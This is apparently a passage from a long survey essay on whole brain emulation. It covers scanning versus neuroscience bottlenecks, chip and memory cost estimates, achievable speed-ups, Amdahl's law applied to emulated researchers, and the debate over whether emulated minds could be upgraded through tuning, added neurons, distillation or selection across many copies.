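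They suggested more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. In Sandberg's model, if scanning comes last, a few scanned people may become the templates for a great many copies. But if scanning comes first, neuroscience is likely to be the last piece to arrive, which is the order that allows a large overhang. Their two recommendations therefore conflict if the neuroscience takes decades after scanning.

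### Which piece looks likely to come last?

Sandberg's main version favoured hardware as the bottleneck, but the best recent survey of the field points towards neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes existing models as "severely data-constrained". Researchers can map the wiring of ever larger brains, but they have never recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The report expects single-cell recordings in large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. Researchers also cannot yet reliably predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

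If the brain models were ready today, the first emulations would be rare and expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating brains of mammalian size. Sandberg counted only processing power, because he assumed that computers would have enough memory many years before they had enough processing power.

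Human emulation is not yet possible. The memo quotes an estimate from Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. If the stock of chips doubled only every two years until 2048, it could run about four million emulations by then, though its owners would have to take those chips away from other work. Even so, the present state of the field makes an overhang of computing power more likely than the 56% in Sandberg's main version.

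The order also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers can emulate small animals first, and people can estimate when human brains will follow. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a human brain needs 1,000 to 2,000 times as much processing as a mouse brain. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a project could afford an emulated mouse about twenty years before an emulated human. If neuroscience comes last, Sandberg expects breakthroughs that could surprise a public that had long since stopped following the field.

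### Miller's expensive first emulation

In "Billion Dollar Bots", a guest post in the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky republished, the economist James Miller described a scenario in which emulations would arrive with ample warning. He argued that the first people to emulate a mind would win a permanent place in history, so rich individuals and firms would fund the work even at a loss. A group with $300 million would rent computers at off-peak times instead of buying them. If it needed only a thousand hours to prove its success, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. The emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

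At a tenth of human speed, a thousand hours of computing gives the emulation 100 hours of experience, at $3 million an hour. Cutting that to $100 an hour would take fifteen halvings, or thirty years if the cost halved every two years. If engineers also made the software a thousand times more efficient, it would take ten years.

Miller thought that during those years, expectations would change the world well before emulations changed the economy. Because everyone would see that the cost was going to fall, governments would put trillions of dollars into crash programmes, and the American and Chinese armed forces might each take large risks to develop emulations first. Hanson replied that nobody need treat it as a race.

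Even trillions of dollars would not cause an immediate intelligence explosion. At $3 billion per machine, $1 trillion buys about 330 emulations, which at a tenth of human speed would do the work of about 33 people. The money would speed up the transition by funding research and new chip factories, which take years.

Miller's slow emulation could start sooner than a full-speed one because it needs less processing power. But it needs just as much memory, because the computer has to hold the whole brain at any speed. If memory is the bottleneck, running slowly brings the first emulation forward by less than Miller supposed.

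### Copying a finished design

Hardware prices affect how many emulations start, but the ability to emulate a mind could appear all at once. Katja Grace, who ran the *Superintelligence* reading group, argues in *Discontinuous paths* that technology almost always improves smoothly because people design it step by step. Emulation could be an exception because it copies a design that is already finished.

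Commenters on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* offered some precedents for sudden progress. One said that the Human Genome Project spent most of its time improving its methods and read the largest share of the genome in its final year. Another mentioned Nimbus, a cipher whose designer believed that breaking it would require trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. A cryptanalyst broke it with about a thousand steps of work. Nimbus had been published less than a year earlier, though, and long-studied ciphers are rarely broken so suddenly. Brain emulation may be more like Nimbus than like a long-studied cipher, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it.

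In another reply, a commenter raised the more serious difficulty that people learning to copy a brain would also learn how it works, and could use that knowledge to build better AI or cheaper emulations along the way. The commenter still thought emulation was unusually likely to bring a big jump, especially if scanners and computers became very good while neuroscience stayed poor.

Miller's scenario shows that an abrupt arrival need not have abrupt effects. The first emulation of a person could appear overnight, but at $3 million an hour few employers would care. Grace's jump has its full effect on the economy only when cheap hardware is already available.

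### Would a half-working emulation be any use?

Partly working emulations would spread the change over a longer period if they could earn money. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial successes must come first, because researchers will get expensive and noisy results for years before they get good ones, and some features of the brain will be much harder to copy than others. But the essay predicts that the main users of these partial results will be AI developers, who would use them to build better AI. A copy with the right electrical activity and no ability to learn might behave like the original for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes. According to the essay, such a copy would be about as useful as a present-day language model.

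An emulation would also cost far more to run than a language model. By the 2026 memo's figures, a language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at about $40,000 an hour. In 1994, a clumsy, forgetful emulation might have found buyers because no other machine could do its work. Today it would have to compete with AI, so early sales are unlikely to make the start of the transition smoother.

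Progress in the research itself might do so. The memo separates the brain's processes by how long they take. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, by rules that scientists understand fairly well. Connections strengthen and weaken over minutes to hours, and the wiring changes over days to weeks. The slower the process, the less well scientists understand it. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these slower changes might resemble a person after long drug use, still recognisable but with altered learning and emotions.

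The first emulations might therefore stay sane for a minute, later ones for a day, and eventually for years. One that lasted a day could do useful work, since its owner could restart it every morning from the saved original with a page of notes. But it could not become an expert in anything new, so Shulman's plan to have one copy learn a speciality and then duplicate it would not work until emulations could learn over months.

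These stages could be years apart, which would give people time to adjust between them. But with a large hardware overhang, each stage would reach millions of copies almost as soon as the first copy worked, so the transition would start as a series of jumps separated by long waits.

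## How fast could emulated minds run, and how much would the speed help?

An owner with more hardware than one emulation needs could run extra copies or run the same copy faster. An emulation's speed-up is the ratio of the time it experiences to calendar time, so at a speed-up of 10 it experiences ten days in one calendar day. Forecasts of the achievable speed-up range from about 5 to a million, and most of that gap comes from different assumptions about the computer.

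### Ten thousand steps for each second of thought

A neuron adds up the signals that reach it, and when the total crosses a threshold, it sends out a brief signal called a spike. The spike reaches other neurons after a delay of at least 0.1 milliseconds in the usual models. For that long, nothing one neuron does can affect another, so the chips simulating a brain can each work on their own neurons independently. Then they have to exchange spikes, because a chip that ran ahead of the others would compute its neurons' behaviour without spikes that should have changed it.

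Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide each simulation step into four phases. Every processor core first updates its own neurons and records which fired. The cores then gather these spikes into packets, send the packets to the receiving neurons, and add each spike's effect to its targets. On their hardware, no core can move on until all have finished, so the slowest core determines the speed.

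One second of experience takes 10,000 of these steps. At human speed the machine has 100 microseconds for each step, and at a speed-up of N it has 100/N microseconds. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructive community race* that this time soon runs out. At a speed-up of 100, each step has to fit into one microsecond, and a message on a modern data-centre network takes about half a microsecond to arrive. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, need at least 2.5 microseconds to start a new task. One widely used simulator starts four tasks per step, which alone limits it to a speed-up of about 10.

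The standard speed test is a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In 2018 every system ran it slower than real time. Schöfmann and colleagues now hold the record, running it at 22.7 times real time on four Graphcore AI chips, which put fast memory beside every core. With eight chips, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time at best, because communication between the chips added more time than the extra cores saved. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as this model, so it could never fit on a handful of chips.

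### Simulations the size of a human brain

Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but none of them emulates anyone because the programs use MRI scans only to estimate how strongly regions connect, then assign individual synapses at random.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schöfmann and colleagues (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 chips | 22.7 times real time |
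| Lu and colleagues (published 2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 1/65 to 1/119 of real time |
| Feng and colleagues (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 supercomputer nodes | not reported |

The middle row comes from *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired thirty times. The model left out learning and signal delays between neurons, and it used time steps of one millisecond, ten times coarser than usual. A faithful emulation would need much more computation for each second of brain activity.

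Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran the largest network so far on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used two techniques that matter for emulation. One takes advantage of the long time most spikes in a brain take to arrive. In their model the average delay between processes was about 76 steps, so the program can send most spikes early, while the processors are busy with other work. This loosens the limit that Senk and colleagues describe. If every spike between chips took at least ten steps to arrive, the chips would need to exchange spikes only every tenth step, and a slow network would matter much less. In practice some spikes are due on the next step, so the designer has to keep neurons that are close neighbours on the same chip.

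The other technique saves memory. Because the synapses are random and never change, the program regenerates each neuron's synapses from a short procedure whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to about a fifth in a smaller test. An emulation could not use this technique, because a particular person's synapses hold what that person has learned, and no short procedure would regenerate them.

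The neurons in these models are also very simple. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku that used detailed biophysical neurons. It ran 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes, or about 60 per node, while LineShine held 4.7 million simple neurons per node. The neurons' detail doesn't explain the whole difference, because LineShine's nodes are much more powerful and the Fugaku team was partly testing how far its program would scale. But the comparison does suggest that the computing power an emulation needs depends heavily on how much detail the model has to include for each neuron.

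### What one emulation would cost

The most complete cost estimate is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that put the world's capacity at about 2,000 emulations. It estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, cost about $40,000 an hour in chip rental, and run at most about five times as fast as a person.

The estimate starts from operation counts by Zanichelli and colleagues for a fairly realistic model, in which each neuron has five electrically separate parts. Running 86 billion such neurons and 170 trillion synapses at human speed takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. They thought a cluster like xAI's Colossus could perform that many. According to the memo, their comparison counts circuits built for multiplying dense matrices, which are no use for simulating a brain.

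A program that updated every synapse at every step would have to read the whole brain from memory 10,000 times a second, which would take 400,000 to a million chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of those updates would change nothing. A better program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. The chips then do far less computing, and memory capacity becomes the limit, because the machine still has to hold the state of every synapse, active or not.

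The memo puts that state at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 is lower because it assumes compression:

| What the machine stores | Memory | Chips needed | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, at full numerical precision | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 |
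| Every synapse, at half precision | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | $87,500 |
| Only the stronger synapses | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the strongest synapses | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The central estimate of 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour therefore assumes that engineers can delete a large share of the weakest synapses, and it is also rounded down. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still work without those synapses. If they are kept, a fairer figure is about $90,000 an hour.

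All of these figures are rough. According to the memo, the ideas are the author's own, the text was written jointly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the hardware accounting. The operation counts come from published work. The savings from updating fewer synapses, the effect of deleting weak ones, the number of chips and the limit on speed are back-of-the-envelope estimates made with Claude's help, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of several.

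The chips' computing speed keeps the speed-up below 10. Computing the neurons takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at human speed, or 3 × 10¹³ for each step of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. The 20,000 chips each perform 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so together they need a little over 11 microseconds per step. At a speed-up of 10, a step can last only 10 microseconds, so the chips couldn't finish in time even if spikes travelled instantly. At a speed-up of 5, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves less than 9 for delivering the spikes.

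Up to that limit, running an emulation faster costs almost nothing extra. The owner has to rent 20,000 chips just to hold the brain, and the rent is the same whether the emulation runs at human speed or five times faster. An hour of its thought costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times that speed, so nobody would choose to run one slowly. Even $8,000 is about 40 times the memo's price for a senior professional, which is about $200 an hour.

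Going faster than that requires spreading the neurons over more chips, and the returns soon diminish. If delivering the spikes takes 5 microseconds per step regardless of the number of chips, the speed-up is about 6-fold with 20,000 chips, 16-fold with 200,000, and just under 20-fold with 2 million. The cost of an hour of thought rises from about $6,400 to $24,000 to $200,000. These estimates are optimistic, because Schöfmann and colleagues found that communication takes longer as chips are added.

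### Where a speed-up of a thousand would come from

Hanson imagined much faster minds in *The Age of Em* (2016), his forecast of a society of emulations. His typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a person, and the fastest run about a million times faster. He treats the cost of running an emulation as roughly proportional to its speed across a wide range, so an employer can buy as much speed as a job is worth.

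At a speed-up of 1,000, each 0.1-millisecond step has to finish in 0.1 microseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and one hop between nodes on LineShine takes ten times as long. No data centre full of separate GPUs could run the memo's model at that speed. Reaching Hanson's figures would require a different machine, a different model of the neuron, or both.

The machine would need a separate circuit, with its own memory, for each neuron or small group of neurons. BrainScaleS, a small-scale working example from Heidelberg University, represents each neuron with a dedicated analogue circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. According to Senk and colleagues, though, only a reduced version of the one-square-millimetre model fits on it. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full model would need over 2,000 chips of the newer BrainScaleS-2 design, which hold 131,072 synapses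 each. At that density, a human brain would need about 1.3 billion chips.

Simpler neuron models would help too. If a model that needed one-thirtieth of the computation per neuron were good enough, the 11 microseconds of computing in the memo's estimate would shrink to less than half a microsecond. Using one-millisecond time steps, as Lu and colleagues did, would give the machine ten times longer to finish each step. Nobody knows whether either simplification would preserve the mind. Participants at the 2007 workshop disagreed about how much detail is necessary, and the answer affects speed as much as cost.

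The speed of light would still allow emulated minds to run much faster than brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a spike needs 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. A signal in a cable could cross a building 150 metres wide in about 0.75 microseconds, which is 2,000 times quicker. If the hardware mirrored the layout of the brain, with neighbouring neurons on neighbouring chips, signal travel time alone would allow a speed-up of around a thousand times, even in a large building. A machine the size of a brain could in principle run a million times faster.

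Energy is a harder problem. The four chips in the record run used about 13 billionths of a joule to deliver one spike to one synapse, and BrainScaleS uses about the same. If each of 170 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, delivering them takes about 2.2 megawatts at human speed. Power rises in proportion to speed, so a single emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would draw 2.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. According to figures Senk and colleagues cite, the brain uses less than a trillionth of a joule per event, so there is much room to improve efficiency, but Hanson's typical emulation would need most of that improvement.

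The two forecasts are compatible because the memo assumes a detailed model running on general-purpose chips of the 2020s, while Hanson describes a later industry that designs its hardware for emulation. The first emulations would probably run at a small multiple of human speed, if they reached human speed at all. Speed-ups in the thousands would require purpose-built machines, which take years to design and manufacture.

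### How much sooner would the work be done?

Suppose a project takes a person one year, and a fraction f of that year is thinking. The rest, 1 − f, goes on waiting for things that happen at their own pace, such as an experiment. If the person is replaced by an emulation with a speed-up of s, the thinking takes f/s and the waiting takes as long as before. The project takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so work proceeds faster by a factor of

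1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl used in 1967 to show that adding processors helps little when part of a program has to run in sequence. It also explains Thorstad's limit, that a process can speed up at most tenfold if one-tenth of it can't go faster.

For research that is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, a speed-up of 5 makes work go 3.6 times faster, and a speed-up of 1,000 makes it go 9.9 times faster. The results are very sensitive to the share of waiting:

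| Share of the work that is thinking | Speed-up of 5 | Speed-up of 20 | Speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 17 | 91 |
| 100% | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |

The memo's limit and Hanson's typical speed differ by a factor of 200, but the research in the second row would go less than three times faster at the higher speed. Pure mathematics, which needs almost no experiments, would go the full 200 times faster. The speed of emulations therefore matters a great deal for theory, much less for laboratory science, and even less for an economy that has to build things.

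Some work that looks like pure thinking also involves waiting. A programmer with a speed-up of 1,000 who runs a one-minute test on an ordinary computer will experience a wait of almost 17 hours. But tests on other emulations also go faster. At a speed-up of 5, engineers can find out in six days whether an altered mind stays sane for a month of its own experience. Shulman's loop would therefore benefit in two ways, because both the engineers and their test subjects run faster.

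Applying Amdahl's law to a faster researcher assumes that she does the same project in the same way. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more computing power usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, an emulated scientist running at a speed-up of 1,000 would have about 27 years during a ten-day experiment, which she could use to analyse earlier data, plan the next experiment and work on other projects. Better planning might mean fewer experiments and so less waiting. Extra thought helps a great deal in fields where theory is good enough to predict results, but not much when the only way to learn whether a drug works is to test it in people.

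Sotala also argues that small differences in speed matter. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month every year, and he thinks this would let it outcompete any equally skilled mind with the same resources. Amdahl's law reduces this advantage only slightly. For research that is 90% thinking, the faster mind still gains about 32 days a year. Finishing a month earlier can decide a patent race, but where the work divides easily, a rival can make up a 10% difference by running one more copy for every ten.

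Running more copies is a poor substitute for running faster when each step depends on the one before, as in learning a profession. If the copy that Shulman would train in a missing speciality needs five years of study, it would finish in a year at a speed-up of 5 and in less than two days at 1,000. His million researchers, running a thousand times faster than people, would each experience 83 years in a month, enough for a research field to mature and change direction several times. At a speed-up of 5, they would each experience five months, enough for many small improvements.

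A fast mind also ages quickly. At a speed-up of 1,000, a century of experience takes about five weeks, and nobody knows how a human mind would behave after living much longer than any human has. If the first emulations stay sane for only a day of their own time, they will last 86 seconds of real time at that speed. Running a mind faster makes it wear out sooner but doesn't increase how much it can do before then.

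### When colleagues run at different speeds

Every delay in the outside world feels longer to a fast emulation, in proportion to its speed-up. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from London to New York and back takes at least about 60 milliseconds, which people barely notice. The table shows how long this and other delays would feel to faster minds. Its last column assumes that a conversation feels natural if signals add at most a tenth of a second to each reply.

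| Speed-up | London to New York and back feels like | A person's ten-second answer feels like | Greatest distance for natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 seconds | 50 seconds | 2,000 km |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 2.8 hours | 10 km |
| 1,000,000 | 17 hours | 4 months | 10 metres |

At a speed-up of 5, working with people would be tedious but possible. An emulation could message a human colleague and wait for slow replies, or drop to human speed for a meeting. At 1,000, signal delays would limit a team spread across two continents to written messages. Fast emulations would have to work with partners who ran at about the same speed and were in the same city, or in the same room at a speed-up of a million.

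Pausing an emulation between replies would spare it the boredom, but its owner would still have to pay for the chips. Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, so a paused one occupies as many as a running one unless the owner moves it to cheaper storage and gives the chips to someone else.

Amdahl's law also applies to teams that mix people and emulations. Suppose a person has to do 1% of a project's thinking, perhaps by approving each stage. With emulations sped up 5 times, the whole project runs 4.8 times as fast (third row of the earlier table), so removing the person would make it only 4% faster. With emulations sped up 1,000 times, the project runs 91 times as fast, and removing the person would make it eleven times faster. A firm with slow emulations would therefore lose very little speed by keeping people involved in its decisions, while a firm with very fast ones would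 be under heavy pressure to leave people out, as would its competitors.

Differences in speed can also be useful, because a fast mind has more time to keep up with a large organisation. A manager with a speed-up of 5 could spend an hour of her own time on each of five human-speed colleagues every working hour, and one with a speed-up of 1,000 could do the same for a thousand. These colleagues would have to send her written reports, because in a meeting she could only listen as fast as they talk.

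## Could an emulated mind be made smarter as well as faster?

An emulation running 1,000 times faster than the original person's brain would have far more time to think, but the same mental limits. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that people can hold only about four or five items in working memory at once. A faster copy would have the same limit, so it would reach the point where the original loses track of a long argument sooner, and lose track there too. Raising the limit would require changing the mind itself. Nobody has an emulation to experiment on, so the dispute over whether emulations could be upgraded is mostly about how much engineers would need to understand before they could make such a change.

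### Five kinds of change

Proposals for improving an emulation fall into five kinds, which demand very different amounts of knowledge.

A more efficient simulation runs the same mind on less hardware. Surgery has no equivalent, since a surgeon can't make the same person run on fewer cells. To achieve this, engineers need to know which details of a neuron affect its neighbours, but not how neurons together produce a thought.

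Tuning imitates a drug or an electrical stimulator by changing settings the brain already has, such as how easily a group of neurons fires or how strongly a receptor responds. A drug acts wherever it reaches the right receptor, but in software an engineer could change one type of receptor in one region, keep the change for exactly a month, and undo everything by loading a saved copy. She needs only a rough idea of which settings are worth trying, but the settings have to exist in the model. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, existing models of how synapses change over time have no inputs for the molecular machinery through which drugs, hormones and sleep affect learning. An emulation built on such a simplified model would need less computing power, but engineers could not tune it to imitate those effects.

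One way to make an emulation smarter might be to add neurons or connections. Bostrom thinks programmers could easily add neurons to one area of the cortex and see what happened. An emulation's size isn't limited by a skull, and its new cells don't need a blood supply. But each new neuron needs thousands of connections of suitable strengths, and random ones would mostly add noise. Either someone has to know what the connections should be, or the emulation has to form them by learning, which requires a good model of the slow changes in the brain that neuroscientists understand least.

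Attached software modules are separate programs that exchange signals directly with the emulated neurons. Bostrom argues that seeing feels effortless, despite the enormous amount of computation it takes, because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, while textbook geometry feels hard because the brain has none. A mind with dedicated machinery for engineering or programming would therefore have a great advantage over one that has to reason its way through. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex", which would recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure, much as people see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. A module could read and write every neuron in an emulation, which no implant can do in a living brain. But its designer would have to know how the brain represents a program or a bridge, which requires more understanding than any of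 the other changes. Without that knowledge, the emulation would have to operate the module through a screen and keyboard, as people already do with software.

Selection means altering many copies in different ways, testing them, and keeping the best. The alterations come from the other kinds of change. All the copies can start from the same saved moment, so they don't have the prior differences that complicate medical trials, and none can do better on a test by having seen it before. Engineers can use selection without knowing why the winning change works, as long as the test measures what they want.

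### Why a copied brain may be hard to improve

The most basic doubt comes from Chalmers, whose argument for an intelligence explosion needs a step from human-level AI to something more intelligent. He bases that step on an "extendible method", a way of making minds that can itself be easily improved to produce more intelligent ones. Machine learning looks extendible, because a better learning algorithm or a longer period of learning should yield a more capable system. Ordinary reproduction does not, because getting better at conceiving does not give parents a more intelligent child.

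Emulation is like reproduction in that doing it better does not make the result smarter. Better scanners and neuron models make the copy more faithful, and a perfectly faithful copy is exactly as intelligent as the original. Chalmers concludes that emulation alone will not take anyone beyond human intelligence. He thinks it could still help, because fast emulations could do the research, engineers might learn to modify them, and experiments on them could reveal how thinking works. He also considers whether human brains might sit at a local maximum, where every small change makes them worse even though better designs exist. He finds this not very plausible but does not rule it out.

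In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky republished, Yudkowsky listed the "difficulty of modifying the brainware without superhuman intelligence" as a drawback of emulations. If he was right, making an emulation superhuman would require a mind that was already superhuman. Brains did not evolve to be easy to edit. People often recover well from brain injuries, but that resilience evolved in response to things that happen to animals, which do not include doubling the number of neurons in one region while leaving the rest of the brain unchanged.

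Hanson questions how much anyone would gain from modifying emulated minds. In *The Age of Em*, he assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so only a limited set of tweaks will be useful. He expects an initial burst of exploration, after which the range of workable tweaks would grow slowly, perhaps without adding much value. In a 2016 mailing-list exchange, a critic objected that the brain is highly modular, so an emulation could protect its most important memories and clear out accumulated clutter. Hanson replied in *Critical take on The Age of Em* that the evidence did not show the brain to be more modular than most software, and that hoping it would be vastly easier to modify sounded like wishful thinking.

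Hanson's forecast assumes that emulated minds can be tweaked only in limited ways. He needs this assumption to describe a society of recognisably human minds, but he has no measurements to back it up. The comparison with software gives it some support, since large programs also have modules and programmers still struggle to change old ones safely.

### Does making a mind cheaper mean understanding it?

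Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's forecast of much cheaper emulations, arguing that anyone who could cut the cost that far without driving the mind insane could also improve it. He could believe that someone might emulate a bird, but found it much harder to believe that they could then make the emulated bird several orders of magnitude cheaper without understanding how it worked. On this view, making an emulation much cheaper and making it smarter require the same understanding of the brain.

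Whether this is right depends on where the savings come from. The 2026 memo estimates that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would cut the computing resources an emulation needs by a factor of 10 to 50, and that storing numbers at half the precision would halve them again. Together these changes give a 20- to 100-fold reduction, and neither requires knowing what a neuron is for. Hanson's defence, that the first emulation would contain a great deal of needless detail, works well for savings like these.

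The memo's price of $40,000 an hour already includes them, however, so a further thousandfold saving would have to come from elsewhere. The memo suggests distillation, in which engineers record the signals going into and out of a brain region, train an artificial neural network to reproduce them, and replace the region with the network. It cites a central estimate that a computer could match the brain's cognitive work with 10¹⁵ operations a second. The emulation needs about 300 to 1,000 times as many, so there may be room for another large saving.

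Distillation doesn't require understanding the region either. The network learns to imitate it, and the network's makers may understand the copy no better than the original. They can test the copy by feeding it the signals the original received and comparing the outputs. This test doesn't work for an improved region, because its outputs should differ from the original's and nobody knows what they should be.

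In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson again compares emulating a brain to running old software on a new computer. A programmer could make the emulator ten times faster without knowing how to improve the software it runs.

Yudkowsky's argument fails in general, because engineers can compress a mind by checking that its behaviour stays the same. The argument is stronger when the effects of a change take a long time to appear. The memo offers a guess that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds with reasonable resources, but expresses much less confidence that it could capture how their memories and beliefs develop over months or years. To check those, engineers might have to run the original and the compressed copy side by side for years of experience. Knowing which parts of the brain store beliefs, and how, would spare them much of that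 work and also help them improve the mind.

If compression cut the computing needed to run an emulated mind a thousandfold, the same computers could test a thousand times as many altered minds. This would also bring upgrades closer without any new insight, so Yudkowsky's conclusion could be right even if compression requires no understanding.

### Testing changes on thousands of copies

Sotala agrees that a mind has to understand its own architecture to know which modifications are sensible. He expects this to be harder for an emulation than for an AI, which could read its own design documents. He cites a production-planning benchmark on which better algorithms improved performance about 43,000-fold between 1988 and 2003, but people designed and understood those programs, so the figure is a poor guide to emulations. His other suggestion, experimenting on thousands or even millions of copies,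 is better suited to emulations.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) begins with gains that require no changes to the emulated mind. People work much better at some times than at others, so an owner could save an emulation when it is most rested and focused, run a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The gain comes only once, and the copies are no smarter than the original person at their best.

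Shulman expects more from experiments that build on one another. Researchers could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, and use the best as the starting point for the next generation. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive. Some improvements would work only in copies descended from the same person, while others would also work in unrelated emulations. Genetic changes that act while a brain is growing would be much harder to imitate, because researchers would have to simulate a childhood to see their effect.

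The method depends on deleting failed copies to free hardware, so Shulman thinks it favours groups of copies willing to die for the group. Yudkowsky said that an economist who describes such a process should at least mention that it involves torture and murder. Hanson did not find the process obviously unethical if the emulation had volunteered.

A forum proposal extends the idea by running an evolutionary algorithm on emulations. The algorithm makes many copies with small random changes, scores each for general intelligence, keeps the best, and changes those again. Because people understand brains so poorly, this process could easily change what the minds want as well, according to the proposal. One suggested safeguard is to stop after modest gains and let the slightly smarter minds work out a better method.

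Small changes to an emulated brain may make it much smarter, since people differ widely in ability even though their brains follow nearly the same plan. But these differences show only that changes can move a mind within the human range, and an owner could get the same benefit more cheaply by scanning a more talented person. Going beyond that range requires features that no human brain has, or a combination of features that no one person has.

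### How many trials fit in a year?

Suppose it takes a year of experience to judge whether an altered mind is better and still sane. At a speed-up of 5, that year takes 73 days, so the chips needed for one emulation can complete five trials in a calendar year. The table applies this to the 2026 memo's estimates that all the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations and that renting the chips for each would cost $40,000 an hour.

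| Share of AI chips | Emulations at once | One-year trials per calendar year | Rent for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 100 | $7 billion |
| 100% | 2,000 | 10,000 | $700 billion |

Each trial costs about $70 million. If an emulation had 100 settings, such as the strength of particular receptors in particular regions, and an engineer could turn each one up or down, there would be 200 ways to change one setting, 19,800 ways to change two, and about 1.3 million ways to change three. A project with 1% of the chips would need two years to try each single change once. With all the chips, it could try every pair of changes in about two years and every set of three in about 130 years.

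Researchers need to test each change on many copies, because luck affects how much anyone gets done in a year. If the output of identical copies typically varies by 10%, they need about 16 altered copies and 16 unaltered ones to detect a 10% improvement reliably. For a 1% improvement, they need about 1,600 of each. The project with 1% of the chips could therefore test about five changes a year, and only if their effects were large.

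Researchers would need far less testing if they rejected bad changes early. They could run 1,000 altered copies for one day of experience each, keep the best 100 for another month, and keep the best 10 of those for another year. This takes 21 years of experience in total instead of 1,000, and 20 emulations could finish it in under four months. But it works only if results from the first day predict results over the year. A change that makes a mind more alert at first but slowly damages its memory would pass the early tests. According to the forum proposal, measuring ability also takes time because the candidates have to attempt difficult problems.

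The length of a trial sets the pace of improvement even when hardware is plentiful. If each generation has to live for a subjective year and the best change in each raises ability by 5%, doubling ability takes 14 generations. That is nearly three years at a speed-up of 5. At a speed-up of 1,000, a generation lasts less than nine hours, and doubling takes about five days. The extra speed would do little for laboratory science, but it would greatly shorten these trials because the mind being tested runs on a computer.

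More hardware would mainly let engineers test more changes. By 2048, the world's chips might be able to run four million emulations, which could complete 20 million trials a year, enough to try every triple in the example about 15 times. Blind search would therefore be powerful if emulations arrived late, with a large hardware overhang, whereas on 2026 hardware engineers would need good guesses about what to change. All of this assumes that some changes to the settings would be improvements. If the human brain is at a local maximum, more trials won't help.

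### What Bostrom expects after the first emulation

Bostrom expects progress to become much easier once the first human emulation works, because improving it is "essentially a software problem". He expects programmers to add neurons, optimise the code and look for simpler models of neurons. He also expects the owners to scan people with other talents and learn how to manage workers they can copy and reset.

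Of the changes Bostrom lists, only the extra neurons would make a mind better than the one in the scan. The others would make it cheaper, replace it with a different person, or organise the copies more efficiently. His list gives good reason to expect owners to get much more work out of emulations soon after they arrive, but little reason to expect large gains in the quality of the emulations' thinking. He says that a more fundamental reorganisation of the emulated brain would move from emulation into AI.

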